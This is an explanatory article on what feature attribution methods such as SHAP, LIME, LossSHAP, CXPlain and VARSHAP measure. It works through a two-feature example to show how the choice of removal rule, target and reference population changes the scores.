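# What feature attributions measure: change in a prediction, in a loss, or in performance and output across a dataset

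## Removing features and recording what changes

Feature attribution techniques score each input of a trained machine-learning model by how much it mattered. These inputs, called features, might be the floor area of an apartment, a patient's age, or a patch of pixels in an image. A large model has no formula that a person could usefully read, so the people who build or audit one often use these scores to find out what it depends on.

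"Mattered" can mean several things. The LMU Munich lecture slides *Interpretable Machine Learning* list a feature's contribution to the model's prediction, to its predictive performance and to the variance of its predictions under the heading of feature importance. For the same feature of the same model, these quantities can differ, even in sign. Many attribution methods nevertheless follow the same procedure of removing features from the model, recording how some number changes, and attributing the change to those features. Much of the disagreement over what matters arises because the methods record different numbers.

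### Models, losses and two scales of explanation

A supervised model is a function $f$ fitted to labeled examples. Each example pairs an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ of $d$ features with a label $y$, the known answer for that input. Training adjusts $f$ until its output $f(x)$ tends to be close to the label. $X$ and $Y$ denote an input and its label drawn at random from the population of interest, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over such draws.

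A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how badly the prediction $f(x)$ misses the label $y$ on a single example. It is usually squared error, $(f(x) - y)^2$, for numerical labels and cross entropy for classifiers. Cross entropy is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The average loss over the whole population, which statisticians call the risk, measures the model's performance.

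Explanations come at the same two scales. The online textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses a model that predicts apartment prices. For a 50-square-metre apartment on the second floor, near a park and with a ban on cats, the model predicts €300,000, while its average prediction over all apartments is €310,000. A local explanation describes the model's behaviour on one input, such as why this apartment's prediction is €10,000 below the average. A global explanation describes which features the model relies on across the whole housing market. The two can differ a good deal. If few apartments ban cats, a ban could lower this apartment's predicted price but have little effect on predictions across the market as a whole.

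### Predicting with some inputs missing

Either kind of explanation needs the model's output without certain features, but most models cannot run on only some of their inputs. A model trained on four features needs four values. Leaving one blank produces an error or, worse, a zero that the model treats as a real measurement. Every method therefore needs a rule for feature removal, that is, for computing what the model would output if some of its inputs were unknown.

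Applying such a rule gives a subset prediction, written $F(x_S)$, where $S$ is the set of features whose values are known. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, require that $F(x_S)$ not depend on the values of the features outside $S$, and that it equal the ordinary output $f(x)$ when $S$ contains every feature.

Some popular methods break the first condition. Meaningful Perturbations, a method for images, removes a region by blurring it, but a blurred mountain still looks like a mountain. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on perturbed copies of one input, breaks the condition on tabular data. When it removes a discrete feature, it draws a replacement from every value except the original one, so the replacement still carries information about the original value.

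Other rules are cruder or more expensive. Occlusion, another image method, sets the removed pixels to zero. The first version of a method named IME, from 2009, trained a separate model for every subset of features, which avoids made-up inputs but no longer examines one fixed model. Two rules that average over a distribution of values carry most of the theory:

- Marginal removal averages the model's output over values of the removed features drawn without regard to the known ones: $F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ is the set of removed features.
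- Conditional removal averages the output over values of the removed features that are likely given the known ones: $F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the marginal rule as the most common one for SHAP, a widely used attribution method from 2017. The two rules give identical subset predictions when the features are independent of one another, which Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) state as a theorem in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. When features are correlated, the rules can give the same feature different scores.

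### Three choices that fix a method

In the framework of Covert and colleagues, three choices fully specify a removal-based explanation. The first is the removal rule. The second is the model behaviour, which is the quantity the method records as it removes and restores features. The third is how the method summarises those values for a reader. Covert and colleagues fitted 26 existing methods into this framework, including SHAP, LIME and permutation tests (which shuffle one column of the data and measure how much worse the model gets).

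The three choices are independent, so any removal rule can be combined with any recorded quantity and any summary. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining the parts of old ones. Some existing methods differ in only one choice. Occlusion and CXPlain both remove features one at a time by setting them to zero, but Occlusion records the prediction and CXPlain records the loss. SHAP, LossSHAP, SAGE and Shapley Effects all summarise with the same formula, and when they all use conditional removal, they differ only in what they record.

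That recorded quantity is the target, formally a function $u$ that gives every feature set $S$ a number $u(S)$ computed from the subset prediction. The methods in the framework use six targets. The last column below gives the number of entries for each target in Covert and colleagues' table of methods, which has 29 rows because some methods appear in more than one variant.

| Target | Covers | Plain question | Entries |
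|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction target | One input | Which features pushed this output up or down? | 16 |
| Prediction-loss target | One input and its recorded label | Which features brought this output closer to the label, and which took it further away? | 2 |
| Expected-loss target | One input and all the labels it could have | Which features make for a good prediction here on average, whatever label turns up? | 1 |
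| Output-loss target | One input | Which features are enough to reproduce the model's own output here? | 2 |
| Dataset-loss target | The data distribution, with labels | Which features does the model's performance depend on? | 7 |
| Dataset-output target | The data distribution, without labels | Which features does the model's output depend on, right or wrong? | 1 |

More than half the entries explain a single prediction without using a label. Someone who chooses an attribution method without checking what it measures will therefore probably learn how features affect a single prediction, even if they wanted to know how features affect performance.

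These six are not the only possibilities. Covert and colleagues point out that the same procedure works on a hidden layer of a neural network or on any other function that can accommodate missing inputs. Later work has added to the list. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, record how uncertain a forecast is, and note that different targets yield different attributions, "each answering another question." Fumagalli and colleagues use three targets: the prediction, the negative of the average loss, and the variance of the subset prediction across inputs, which is closely related to the dataset-output target. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) also uses a variance of this kind, with missing features held at a fixed baseline.

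The term "value function" can mislead newcomers, because most authors use it for $u$, which depends on both the removal rule and the recorded quantity. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, but the alternatives they compare are all removal rules: marginal, conditional, and replacement by a single reference point. Their survey concerns explanations of individual predictions, so the target is always the prediction. Methods disagree even when the target is fixed. The survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods can also disagree because their targets differ, and in that case both can be right.

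The five targets that involve a loss carry a minus sign, so $u(S)$ rises as the loss falls, and a positive score means that the feature helps. For the targets that use labels, helping means improving the prediction of the label. For the output-loss and dataset-output targets, it means a closer match to the full model's output, even if that output is wrong. The prediction target has no minus sign, so a positive score means only that the feature raised the output. Some papers, such as Covert, Lundberg and Lee's *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), define the target as the reduction in loss compared with a prediction that uses no features. This shifts every $u(S)$ by the same constant, which cancels when one value is subtracted from another.

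### From a target to one score per feature

A target on $d$ features consists of $2^d$ numbers, one for each subset of the features. With 30 features, that is more than a billion numbers, so they have to be summarized.

The cheapest summary is single-feature removal. It scores feature $i$ by the change in the target when that feature alone goes missing from the full set $D$:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

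This takes one extra evaluation per feature. Permutation tests and Occlusion both work this way.

The Shapley value takes more work. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among players who cooperate in a game, and here the features are the players and $u(S)$ is what the set $S$ earns on its own. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* describes features entering a room one by one in random order. Each feature changes the target by some amount as it walks in, and the amount depends on who is already there. The Shapley value of a feature is the average of that change over all possible orders:

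$$\phi_i(u) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \Big( u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \Big).$$

The term in brackets is the change from adding feature $i$ to the set $S$. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of the same size as $S$ that exclude feature $i$, so dividing by it averages the change over sets of equal size. The factor $1/d$ then averages over the $d$ possible sizes, from $0$ to $d-1$.

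In one such step of the apartment example, the model predicts €320,000 when the park and the floor area are known and the other features are filled in from a randomly drawn apartment. Adding the cat ban lowers the prediction to €310,000, a change of −€10,000. The change varies with the set of known features and the random apartment, and the Shapley value averages all these changes. The chapter supposes that the final scores are €30,000 for the park, €10,000 for the floor area, €0 for the floor level and −€50,000 for the cat ban.

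Those scores add up to −€10,000, exactly the gap between this apartment's prediction and the average one. This property has the name efficiency, and it holds for every target:

$$\sum_{i \in D} \phi_i(u) = u(D) - u(\varnothing).$$

The scores add up exactly to the total. A second property, additivity, means that $\phi_i(u + u') = \phi_i(u) + \phi_i(u')$ for any two targets $u$ and $u'$ on the same features. Scores also scale with the target, so the Shapley value of an average of targets is the average of their Shapley values. This connects local scores to global ones for some pairs of targets. The Shapley value also gives equal scores to features that make equal contributions to every set, and zero to a feature that never changes the target. It is the only rule with all of these properties.

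Single-feature removal shares most of these properties, including additivity, but it lacks efficiency. Two made-up targets show how much that can matter. In the first, the two features are redundant, so either one gives the full 10 points alone and adding the other changes nothing. In the second, neither feature gives any points alone, but the two together give 10.

| | $u(\varnothing)$ | $u(\{1\})$ | $u(\{2\})$ | $u(\{1,2\})$ | Single-feature removal | Shapley value |
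|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant features | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| Complementary features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 |

For the redundant pair, removing one feature at a time gives both features a score of zero, because the remaining feature makes up for the missing one. Covert and colleagues make the same criticism of feature ablation, which retrains the model without one feature at a time. Two perfectly correlated features with a lot of predictive power would both look unimportant. For the complementary pair, the removal scores add up to 20, although there are only 10 points to divide. The Shapley value splits the 10 points evenly in both cases. This keeps the total right but hides the difference between the pairs, which is clear from the removal scores.

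Someone who wants to know what would happen if a particular sensor failed needs the removal score. *Shapley Values* warns that a feature's Shapley value is not the difference in the prediction after taking that feature out of the model, so the Shapley value is not simply a better version of single-feature removal. Calculating it exactly for an arbitrary model also requires the target on every feature set, so in practice programs sample random orders, which introduces some error.

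Some other methods add each feature alone to the empty set, some fit an additive model to the values of $u$, and some select a small set of features that gives the target a high value, without assigning scores. Single-feature removal and the Shapley value are enough to show the effect of changing the target.

### A model that uses a feature it should ignore

A very small example makes it possible to compute every target by hand. There are two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They are independent, and each equals $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The label is

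$$Y = 2X_1 + e,$$

where $e$ is noise, also $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and independent of both features. $X_2$ has no part in the label and carries no information about it. The loss is squared error, for which the best possible model outputs the average label for each input, $2x_1$.

The model under examination is a different one:

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2.$$

The model has the right weight on $x_1$, but it has also wrongly learned to use $x_2$. That can happen when a training sample is small and $X_2$ happens to correlate with the noise in it. Comparing a chart of the predictions with a chart of the labels would not reveal the mistake, because both take the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, each a quarter of the time.

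Because the features are independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same four subset predictions. When neither feature is known, the prediction is the average output over all four inputs, $(3 + 1 - 1 - 3)/4 = 0$. When only $x_1$ is known, $X_2$ averages to zero, leaving $2x_1$. When only $x_2$ is known, $2X_1$ averages to zero, leaving $x_2$.

| Known features | Subset prediction |
|---|---|
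| None | $0$ |
| $X_1$ | $2x_1$ |
| $X_2$ | $x_2$ |
| Both | $2x_1 + x_2$ |

Every target turns these four predictions into four numbers, $u(\varnothing)$, $u(\{1\})$, $u(\{2\})$ and $u(\{1,2\})$, and the scores of $X_2$ follow from them. Single-feature removal gives $u(\{1,2\}) - u(\{1\})$. With two features there are only two orders of arrival, so the Shapley value is the average of two changes:

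$$\phi_2(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[u(\{2\}) - u(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[u(\{1,2\}) - u(\{1\})\big].$$

Switching $x_2$ from $-1$ to $+1$ raises the model's output by 2, whatever $x_1$ is, but doesn't change the label. The importance of $X_2$ therefore depends on whether we measure its effect on the output or on the label.

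## Change in one prediction

The prediction target is the subset prediction itself:

$$u_x(S) = F(x_S).$$

The subscript $x$ indicates that the target is defined for one input. The target doesn't depend on a label or a loss. When no features are known, marginal and conditional removal both give the model's average prediction.

### What the methods record

In the framework of Covert and colleagues, occlusion, prediction difference analysis (PredDiff), LIME and SHAP all measure this same number. They differ in which sets of features they remove and how they fill in the removed features.

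PredDiff removes one patch of an image at a time, as Occlusion does, but it fills the patch with values that are likely given the pixels around its border, whereas Occlusion fills it with zeros. LIME removes many random groups of features, fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. SHAP computes Shapley values.

In the running example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$. At the input $(1, 1)$ the target is 0 with no features, 2 with $x_1$ alone, 1 with $x_2$ alone and 3 with both. The Shapley values are

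$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 1) = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 2) = 1.$$

At $(1, -1)$ the four values are 0, 2, −1 and 1, and the scores are 2 and −1. Occlusion gives the same scores at both inputs, because each feature happens to average zero.

LIME would give different scores. It removes a discrete feature by always swapping in a different value, and the only alternative to $+1$ is $-1$. Removing $x_1$ at $(1, 1)$ therefore lowers the output by 4, and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 2. Without its usual penalty on large coefficients, LIME scores the features 4 and 2. The target is the same, but LIME compares the input with its opposite instead of with the average.

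### Direction without correctness

The sign of a score shows whether the feature raised or lowered the output relative to the reference. Because the calculation doesn't use the label, the sign can't show whether that change made the prediction more accurate.

| Input | Output | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 or 3 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 or 3 |

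At $(1, 1)$, the model would predict 2 without $x_2$ and predicts 3 with it. Including $x_2$ reduces the error from 1 to 0 if the label is 3, but increases it from 1 to 2 if the label is 1. The score of $X_2$ is 1 in both cases.

The score is still useful for finding the model's mistake. Someone who already knows that $X_2$ is unrelated to the label can learn from its score of 1 that the model uses it anyway.

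### Which class, and on which scale

A classifier outputs one number per class, so an attribution method needs a choice of class to explain. Covert and colleagues note that methods often use the output for the class of interest. With two classes, the choice only flips the signs of the features' attribution scores when the output is a probability. With more classes, the probabilities add up to 1 for every feature set, so a feature's Shapley values across the classes add up to zero. If a patch of fur raises the probability of "dog" by 0.3, it lowers the other classes' probabilities by 0.3 in total.

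Raw class scores, or logits, have no such constraint. Sarpong and Commey define the model's output as the logit of one target class, before softmax turns logits into probabilities. A feature that adds 2 to the logit of every class would score 2 for whichever class the user picks, although it changes none of the probabilities. Most users pick the class the model predicted, which can leak the prediction into the explanation. This problem belongs under the expected-loss target.

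The scale matters even with two classes. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at $p = 0.50$ and about 4.6 at $p = 0.99$. Suppose the model predicts a probability of 0.99 for one person and 0.50 for another, and removing a feature lowers the log-odds by 2 for both. The first probability falls to about 0.93 and the second to about 0.12. The feature scores 2 for both people on the log-odds scale, but 0.06 for the first and 0.38 for the second on the probability scale.

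Scores computed on one scale can't be converted to the other afterwards, because removing a feature involves averaging, and the curve from log-odds to probability flattens at both ends. Suppose a model's log-odds are $2 + b$, where $b$ is −3, 0 or 3 with equal chance, and an input has $b = 0$. The log-odds are 2 with $b$ known and average 2 with $b$ unknown, so $b$ scores zero. The three possible probabilities are 0.27, 0.88 and 0.99, which average 0.71. The actual probability is 0.88, so $b$ scores +0.17 on the probability scale. Averaging the log-odds first and then converting to a probability would give 0.88 both with and without $b$, and therefore a score of zero.

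In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) point out that learning a feature's value both shifts the expected log-odds and reduces the uncertainty about them. Both effects change a probability score, but only the shift changes a log-odds score. They simulated a million inputs to a logistic model with two independent, normally distributed features. When the average log-odds were 1 and the features' contributions had standard deviations of 2 and 1, the two scores gave a feature different signs for 10.71% of the inputs and different most important features for 5.53%. With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, these figures fell to 0.23% and 0.11%, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over such a small range.

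These rates come from one made-up model and shouldn't be applied to real data. The mechanism is general, though, and is stronger when the final output is a yes or no. In the same simulation, log-odds scores and scores for the accept-or-reject decision disagreed on a sign for 23.94% of the inputs.

Kumar and Chandran advise matching the scale to the use, so a bank that accepts or rejects loan applications would explain the decision, while a bank that forecasts defaults would explain the probability. This is sensible, but they also point out that scores for a yes-or-no decision jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations.

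### Compared with whom

In the running example, the Shapley value of $X_2$ is $x_2$ minus the average of $x_2$ in the reference population, an average that has been zero so far. If $x_2$ is always $+1$ in that population, the Shapley value of $X_2$ changes from 1 to 0 for the input $(1, 1)$ and from −1 to −2 for $(1, -1)$.

Both scores moved by the same amount. Something similar holds for naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up one log-odds contribution per feature. In the two-class case, *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that Shapley values differ from those contributions by a shift that is the same for every individual. For additive models like these, changing the reference only moves the zero point, which doesn't affect comparisons between individuals. It can, however, change the sign of a feature's score, so that a strength becomes a weakness.

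*Do not explain without context* (Woźnica, Pękala et al., 2021) explains a model's prediction of the market value of one goalkeeper, Yuriy Lodygin, whose goalkeeping reflexes are rated 82. Compared with all players, his reflexes are the most important feature and raise his predicted value. Compared with all goalkeepers, they raise it by less. Compared with the most valuable goalkeepers, who have even better reflexes, they lower it. The model and its prediction are the same in all three cases. Only the last comparison would help Lodygin decide what to work on.

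They find a similar reversal in credit scoring. For an applicant who defaulted, use of revolving credit pushes the prediction one way when the reference is all applicants or only those who repaid, and the other way when it is those who defaulted.

This is because every such score is a contrast. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that a Shapley value computed against a population is the average of the Shapley values computed against each of its members, provided the method doesn't condition the replacement values on the known features. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves a similar result and uses it to compute the scores. A score near zero can therefore result from large positive and negative contrasts that cancel out.

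Merrick and Taly also show how a reference can mislead an auditor. In their toy example, a moving company's model hires only men who are good lifters, 90% of applicants are men, and half are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, marginal removal over the applicants gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. Being male gets a low score because most of the applicants he is compared with are also men. If the reference gives all four combinations of the two features equal weight, each feature gets 0.375. An auditor who saw only the 0.05 might conclude that sex hardly matters, even though the model rejects every woman.

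*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference has negligible impact as long as the reference data and the training data follow similar distributions. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) offers some support for this. For a model of Californian house prices, the scores were very similar whether the reference was a random sample, a set of 100 cluster centres or all 16,512 training points. They were quite different when the reference was built around the lowest house price in the training data.

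These results are compatible because attributions change a lot with the choice of reference population but little with the sample drawn from it. The best goalkeepers, for example, are chosen as a reference because they differ from footballers in general. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that the question should determine the reference data. For a person who wants a different outcome, it recommends counterfactual points, which are similar inputs that got the other outcome.

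### Recording the spread of outputs near the input

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, object to the reference population altogether. If a score depends on predictions for the whole population, a change in the model's behaviour far from an input can alter the explanation of that input, even when nothing nearby has changed. Their method replaces both the reference and the target. It adds random noise to the features outside $S$, centred on the input's own values, and records how much the output varies:

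$$u_x(S) = -\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x_S, \tilde X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Here $\tilde X$ is the noisy copy of $x$. The noise is normally distributed and independent across features, and its variance for each feature is that feature's variance in the training data times a constant $\alpha$. The Shapley value of a feature is then the average reduction in output variance from fixing that feature. (The paper's main definition subtracts in the opposite order, which makes the scores negative, but its appendix uses the order given here.)

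Gajewski and colleagues derive the variance from a list of requirements. Adding a constant to every output should not change the score, a deviation of zero should score zero, upward and downward deviations should count equally, and the scores of independent deviations should add up. Up to a scaling factor, squaring the deviation is the only continuous rule that meets them all. Because upward and downward deviations count equally, the scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. For a linear model, a feature with weight $w_i$ gets a score of $w_i^2$ times the variance of its noise. If the features in the running example are treated as continuous, the scores are $4\alpha$ and $\alpha$ at both inputs, although $x_2$ raises the output at one and lowers it at the other.

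The first experiment uses synthetic data on three groups of patients, with 1,000, 5,000 and 5,000 members. In one version, the outcome is $X_1 + 0.2X_2$ for everyone. In the other, the outcome for the third group is $X_1 - 0.05X_1X_2$. The input being explained sits at the centre of the first group, where the rule is the same in both versions. Between the two versions, SHAP's score for $X_2$ changed from positive to negative, while the scores from VARSHAP and LIME stayed about the same. The same thing happened when the exact formulas replaced the trained neural networks, so imperfect training can't be the cause.

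The experiment shows that SHAP depends on how the model behaves for patients very different from the one being explained. Whether that is a flaw, as Gajewski and colleagues say, depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer. Rewriting the rule for 5,000 patients changed the predictions that SHAP compares with this patient's, so an explanation of how this patient differs from the others should change too.

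A second experiment also counts against LIME. The outcome was $|X_1 + X_2|$, and a third feature had no effect on it. For an input near the kink in that function, LIME gave the third feature a substantial score, while SHAP and VARSHAP both gave it a score near zero.

In the broader comparison, Gajewski and colleagues ranked eight configurations of the methods on metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They used three datasets (handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease monitoring) and three models for each. VARSHAP's average rank was between 3.39 and 3.64, depending on the amount of noise, compared with 3.74 for KernelSHAP (a common implementation of SHAP) with replacement values from the data. LIME's ranged from 5.51 to 5.81.

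That lead over KernelSHAP is narrow, and it doesn't come from the faithfulness metrics, which test whether highly scored features affect the output. These tests depend on a reference, as the scores do, because they have to replace features with something. With uniformly drawn replacement values, KernelSHAP came first on all three faithfulness metrics, including one on which the paper's text says VARSHAP leads. With black as the replacement value, LIME came first on all three, and KernelSHAP came last on two.

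VARSHAP did best on metrics that reward concise explanations and on some stability metrics. Squaring probably accounts for part of the conciseness. With equal noise, a feature with a fifth of another's weight gets only a twenty-fifth of the other's score, so the scores concentrate on a few features.

VARSHAP doesn't eliminate the reference either, since someone still has to choose $\alpha$ and the training data still set the noise for each feature. It also measures something different from SHAP. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns over €50,000, and an applicant earns €100,000. If the noise is small, the decision practically never changes, so her income gets a VARSHAP score of about zero. SHAP gives her income a positive score, because other applicants earn too little to qualify. Both scores are correct, because a slightly different income would not have changed her result, but her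 income is the reason she got the loan when others did not.

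## Change in the loss on one labelled example

The prediction-loss target brings in the label, so the sign of a score shows whether a feature improved the prediction or spoiled it. The target is minus the loss on one example, measured against that example's recorded label $y$:

$$v_{xy}(S) = -\ell(F(x_S), y).$$

Two methods explain the loss on a single labelled example. LossSHAP does this with Shapley values. Covert and colleagues show that averaging these values over a whole dataset gives the scores of the global method SAGE. CXPlain instead removes one feature at a time.

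### One input with two possible labels

At the input $(1, 1)$ in the running example, the label is 3 if the noise is $+1$ and 1 if the noise is $-1$. The subset predictions are the same in both cases, but their squared errors differ.

| Known features | Subset prediction | Target if the label is 3 | Target if the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −9 | −1 |
| $X_1$ | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | −4 | 0 |
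| Both | 3 | 0 | −4 |

With label 3, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-1 - (-9)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0 - (-4)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(8 + 4) = 6,$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-4 - (-9)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0 - (-1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(5 + 1) = 3.$$

They add up to 9, which is the whole squared error of the average prediction. With label 1, they are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-1 - (-1)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-4 - 0\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 4) = -2,$$

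$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0 - (-1)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-4 - (-1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 3) = -1.$$

Under the prediction target, the scores were 2 and 1 whatever the label.

$X_1$ gets −2 even though it is the only feature that carries any information about the label and the model gives it the right weight. This is because noise has pulled this label down from 2 to 1. Learning $x_1$ first moves the prediction from 0 to 2, which overshoots the label and leaves the error as large as before. If $x_2$ is already known, the prediction is 1, which happens to match the label, and learning $x_1$ pushes it up to 3.

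A short formula covers all such cases for models that, like this one, simply add up one contribution per feature. With squared error and marginal removal,

$$\phi_i(v_{xy}) = \phi_i(u_x)\,\big(2y - f(x) - b\big),$$

where $b$ is the model's average prediction and $\phi_i(u_x)$ is the feature's score under the prediction target. The bracket is twice the distance from the label to the midpoint between the average prediction and the actual output. Here the midpoint is 1.5. A label of 3 makes the bracket 3, and a label of 1 makes it −1.

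The bracket is the same for every feature, so in an additive model the label rescales all the scores on an example by the same factor. At $(1, 1)$ both features raise the output, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ get scores of the same sign whatever the label is. A single example at that input therefore cannot show that only one of them is informative.

A useful feature can have a negative score even when the model is optimal. For the optimal model, $2x_1$, the score of $X_1$ at $(1, 1)$ is 8 when the label is 3 and 0 when the label is 1. If the noise were $\pm 3$ instead of $\pm 1$, the label could be −1, and $X_1$ would then score −8.

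### What the label adds for a classifier

Cross entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the recorded class, so for a classifier the target is

$$v_{xy}(S) = \ln F_y(x_S).$$

The prediction-loss target is the prediction target on a logarithmic scale, applied to the labelled class. When a model classifies an example correctly, explaining the predicted class on that scale gives the same target. The two targets differ when the model is wrong. If it mistakes a handwritten four for a nine, the strokes that caused the mistake score positively under the prediction target for "nine", but negatively under the prediction-loss target if they also lowered the probability of "four".

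Covert and colleagues show that, for an optimal model with conditional removal, the target equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information between the label and the known features, $\ln \frac{p(y \mid x_S)}{p(y)}$. This measures how much less surprising the label becomes once the features are known.

A feature's score can be negative even when the model uses the feature perfectly. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, a positive test raises the probability to 50%, and the test is the model's only feature. For a patient who tests positive and is ill, the test's score is $\ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61$. For a patient who tests positive and is healthy, it is $\ln(0.5/0.9) = -0.59$. Half of the patients who test positive are healthy, so the test gets a negative score for half of them.

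### Computing LossSHAP for tree models

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced this way of explaining a loss in *Explainable AI for Trees*, along with TreeExplainer, an algorithm that quickly computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees. The loss is a curved function of the model's output, and they note that scores for the output can't easily be converted into exact scores for the loss. Their algorithm therefore fills in the removed features from one reference record at a time, computes the scores for each record, and averages them. They used 200 reference records. Filling in features this way is marginal removal, whereas the framework of Covert and colleagues lists LossSHAP with conditional removal.

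The formula for $v_{xy}$ averages the predictions first and then computes one loss. Processing the reference records one at a time instead means computing a loss for each filled-in input and then averaging the losses. For squared error, this average loss is larger by the variance of the predictions across the filled-in inputs, so a feature gets extra credit for reducing that variance.

In the running example, the variance is 5 with no features known, 1 with $x_1$ known, 4 with $x_2$ known and 0 with both. Knowing $x_1$ always reduces the variance by 4, and knowing $x_2$ always reduces it by 1. With label 1, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ therefore change from −2 and −1 to 2 and 0. With label 3, they change from 6 and 3 to 10 and 4.

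So the useful feature gets a negative score under one calculation and a positive score under the other, for the same model, example and label. Neither score is a mistake. The first calculation compares the model's prediction with the average prediction, and the second compares it with the prediction for a random other record, which is usually a worse forecast than the average. Anyone comparing loss scores from two programs should check which calculation each uses.

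### CXPlain and the trouble with negative scores

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, replace feature $i$ with zero or with its average value, and record the rise in loss:

$$\Delta_i = \ell(F(x_{D \setminus \{i\}}), y) - \ell(f(x), y).$$

They then divide by the total, $\omega_i = \Delta_i / \sum_j \Delta_j$, so that each example's scores become shares that add up to 1, and train a second model to predict these shares from the input alone. Computing the shares for $N$ training examples with $d$ features takes $N(d+1)$ runs of the original model, but the second model can then explain a new prediction in a single pass. It needs labels only during training.

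Schwab and Karlen call CXPlain causal, using the economist Clive Granger's definition, under which one variable causes another if leaving it out makes predictions of the other worse. Covert and colleagues reply that CXPlain is causal only in the sense that every removal-based method is. They add that it is not obvious how to handle negative values of $\Delta_i$. The running example shows how much goes wrong when some values are negative.

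| Input | Label | Rise in loss for $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Shares after dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 3 | 4 and 1 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | −4 and −3 | 0.57 and 0.43 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 3 | 12 and −3 | 1.33 and −0.33 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 1 | 4 and 1 | 0.80 and 0.20 |

In the second row, both features made the prediction worse, but dividing one negative number by another gives a positive share, so they look like helpful features. In the third row, the shares fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and the training objective can't be computed. That objective, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two sets of proportions. It uses the logarithm of each share, which is undefined when the share is negative. If the rises cancelled out, the total would be zero and the shares would be undefined.

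Setting negative rises in the loss to zero would make a harmful feature look irrelevant, and taking absolute values would make it look helpful. Both methods discard the sign, which is the main thing a label adds to an explanation.

The second model also can't know which label a new input will get, so its best prediction under its training objective is the average of the shares it saw for similar inputs. At $(1, 1)$, where the two labels are equally common, the average is 0.69 for $X_1$ and 0.31 for $X_2$. A reader can't tell from these averages that both features increase the error half the time.

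To test CXPlain, Schwab and Karlen masked the highest-scoring pixels in 100 handwritten digits and 100 photographs and measured the change in the model's log-odds. They report that CXPlain was significantly more accurate than most existing methods. The test shows that CXPlain finds pixels that matter to the model, but not whether it handles harmful pixels sensibly. They masked only the highest-scoring pixels, and the scores are shares that don't indicate whether a pixel helped or harmed the prediction.

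### The empty top of a four

Covert and colleagues applied the prediction-loss target to MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a 14-layer neural network to recognise the digits and explained its loss with 25 combinations of removal rule and summary. One image showed a four with the usual gap at the top. A stroke across that gap would make the digit a nine, so the blank pixels there are good evidence for the label. Most of the 25 explanations gave those pixels positive scores.

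The explanations that removed pixels by setting them to zero could not highlight the gap. Blank pixels in these images already have the value zero, so replacing them changes neither the image nor the loss, and their score is exactly zero. The resulting heatmap is free of noise, but it can highlight only ink. A person who reads it as a map of the evidence would conclude that the gap had nothing to do with the model's success.

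Covert and colleagues preferred the heatmap that combined Shapley values with a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the original's outputs from incomplete images. This heatmap had positive scores in two regions, at the top and bottom, that distinguish the four from a nine or an eight. It had negative scores along an unusual curve on the left side of the digit, which suggests that this writer's handwriting lowered the network's confidence in the right answer. Removing pixels one at a time with the same surrogate produced mostly noise, because the neighbouring pixels compensated for each missing one.

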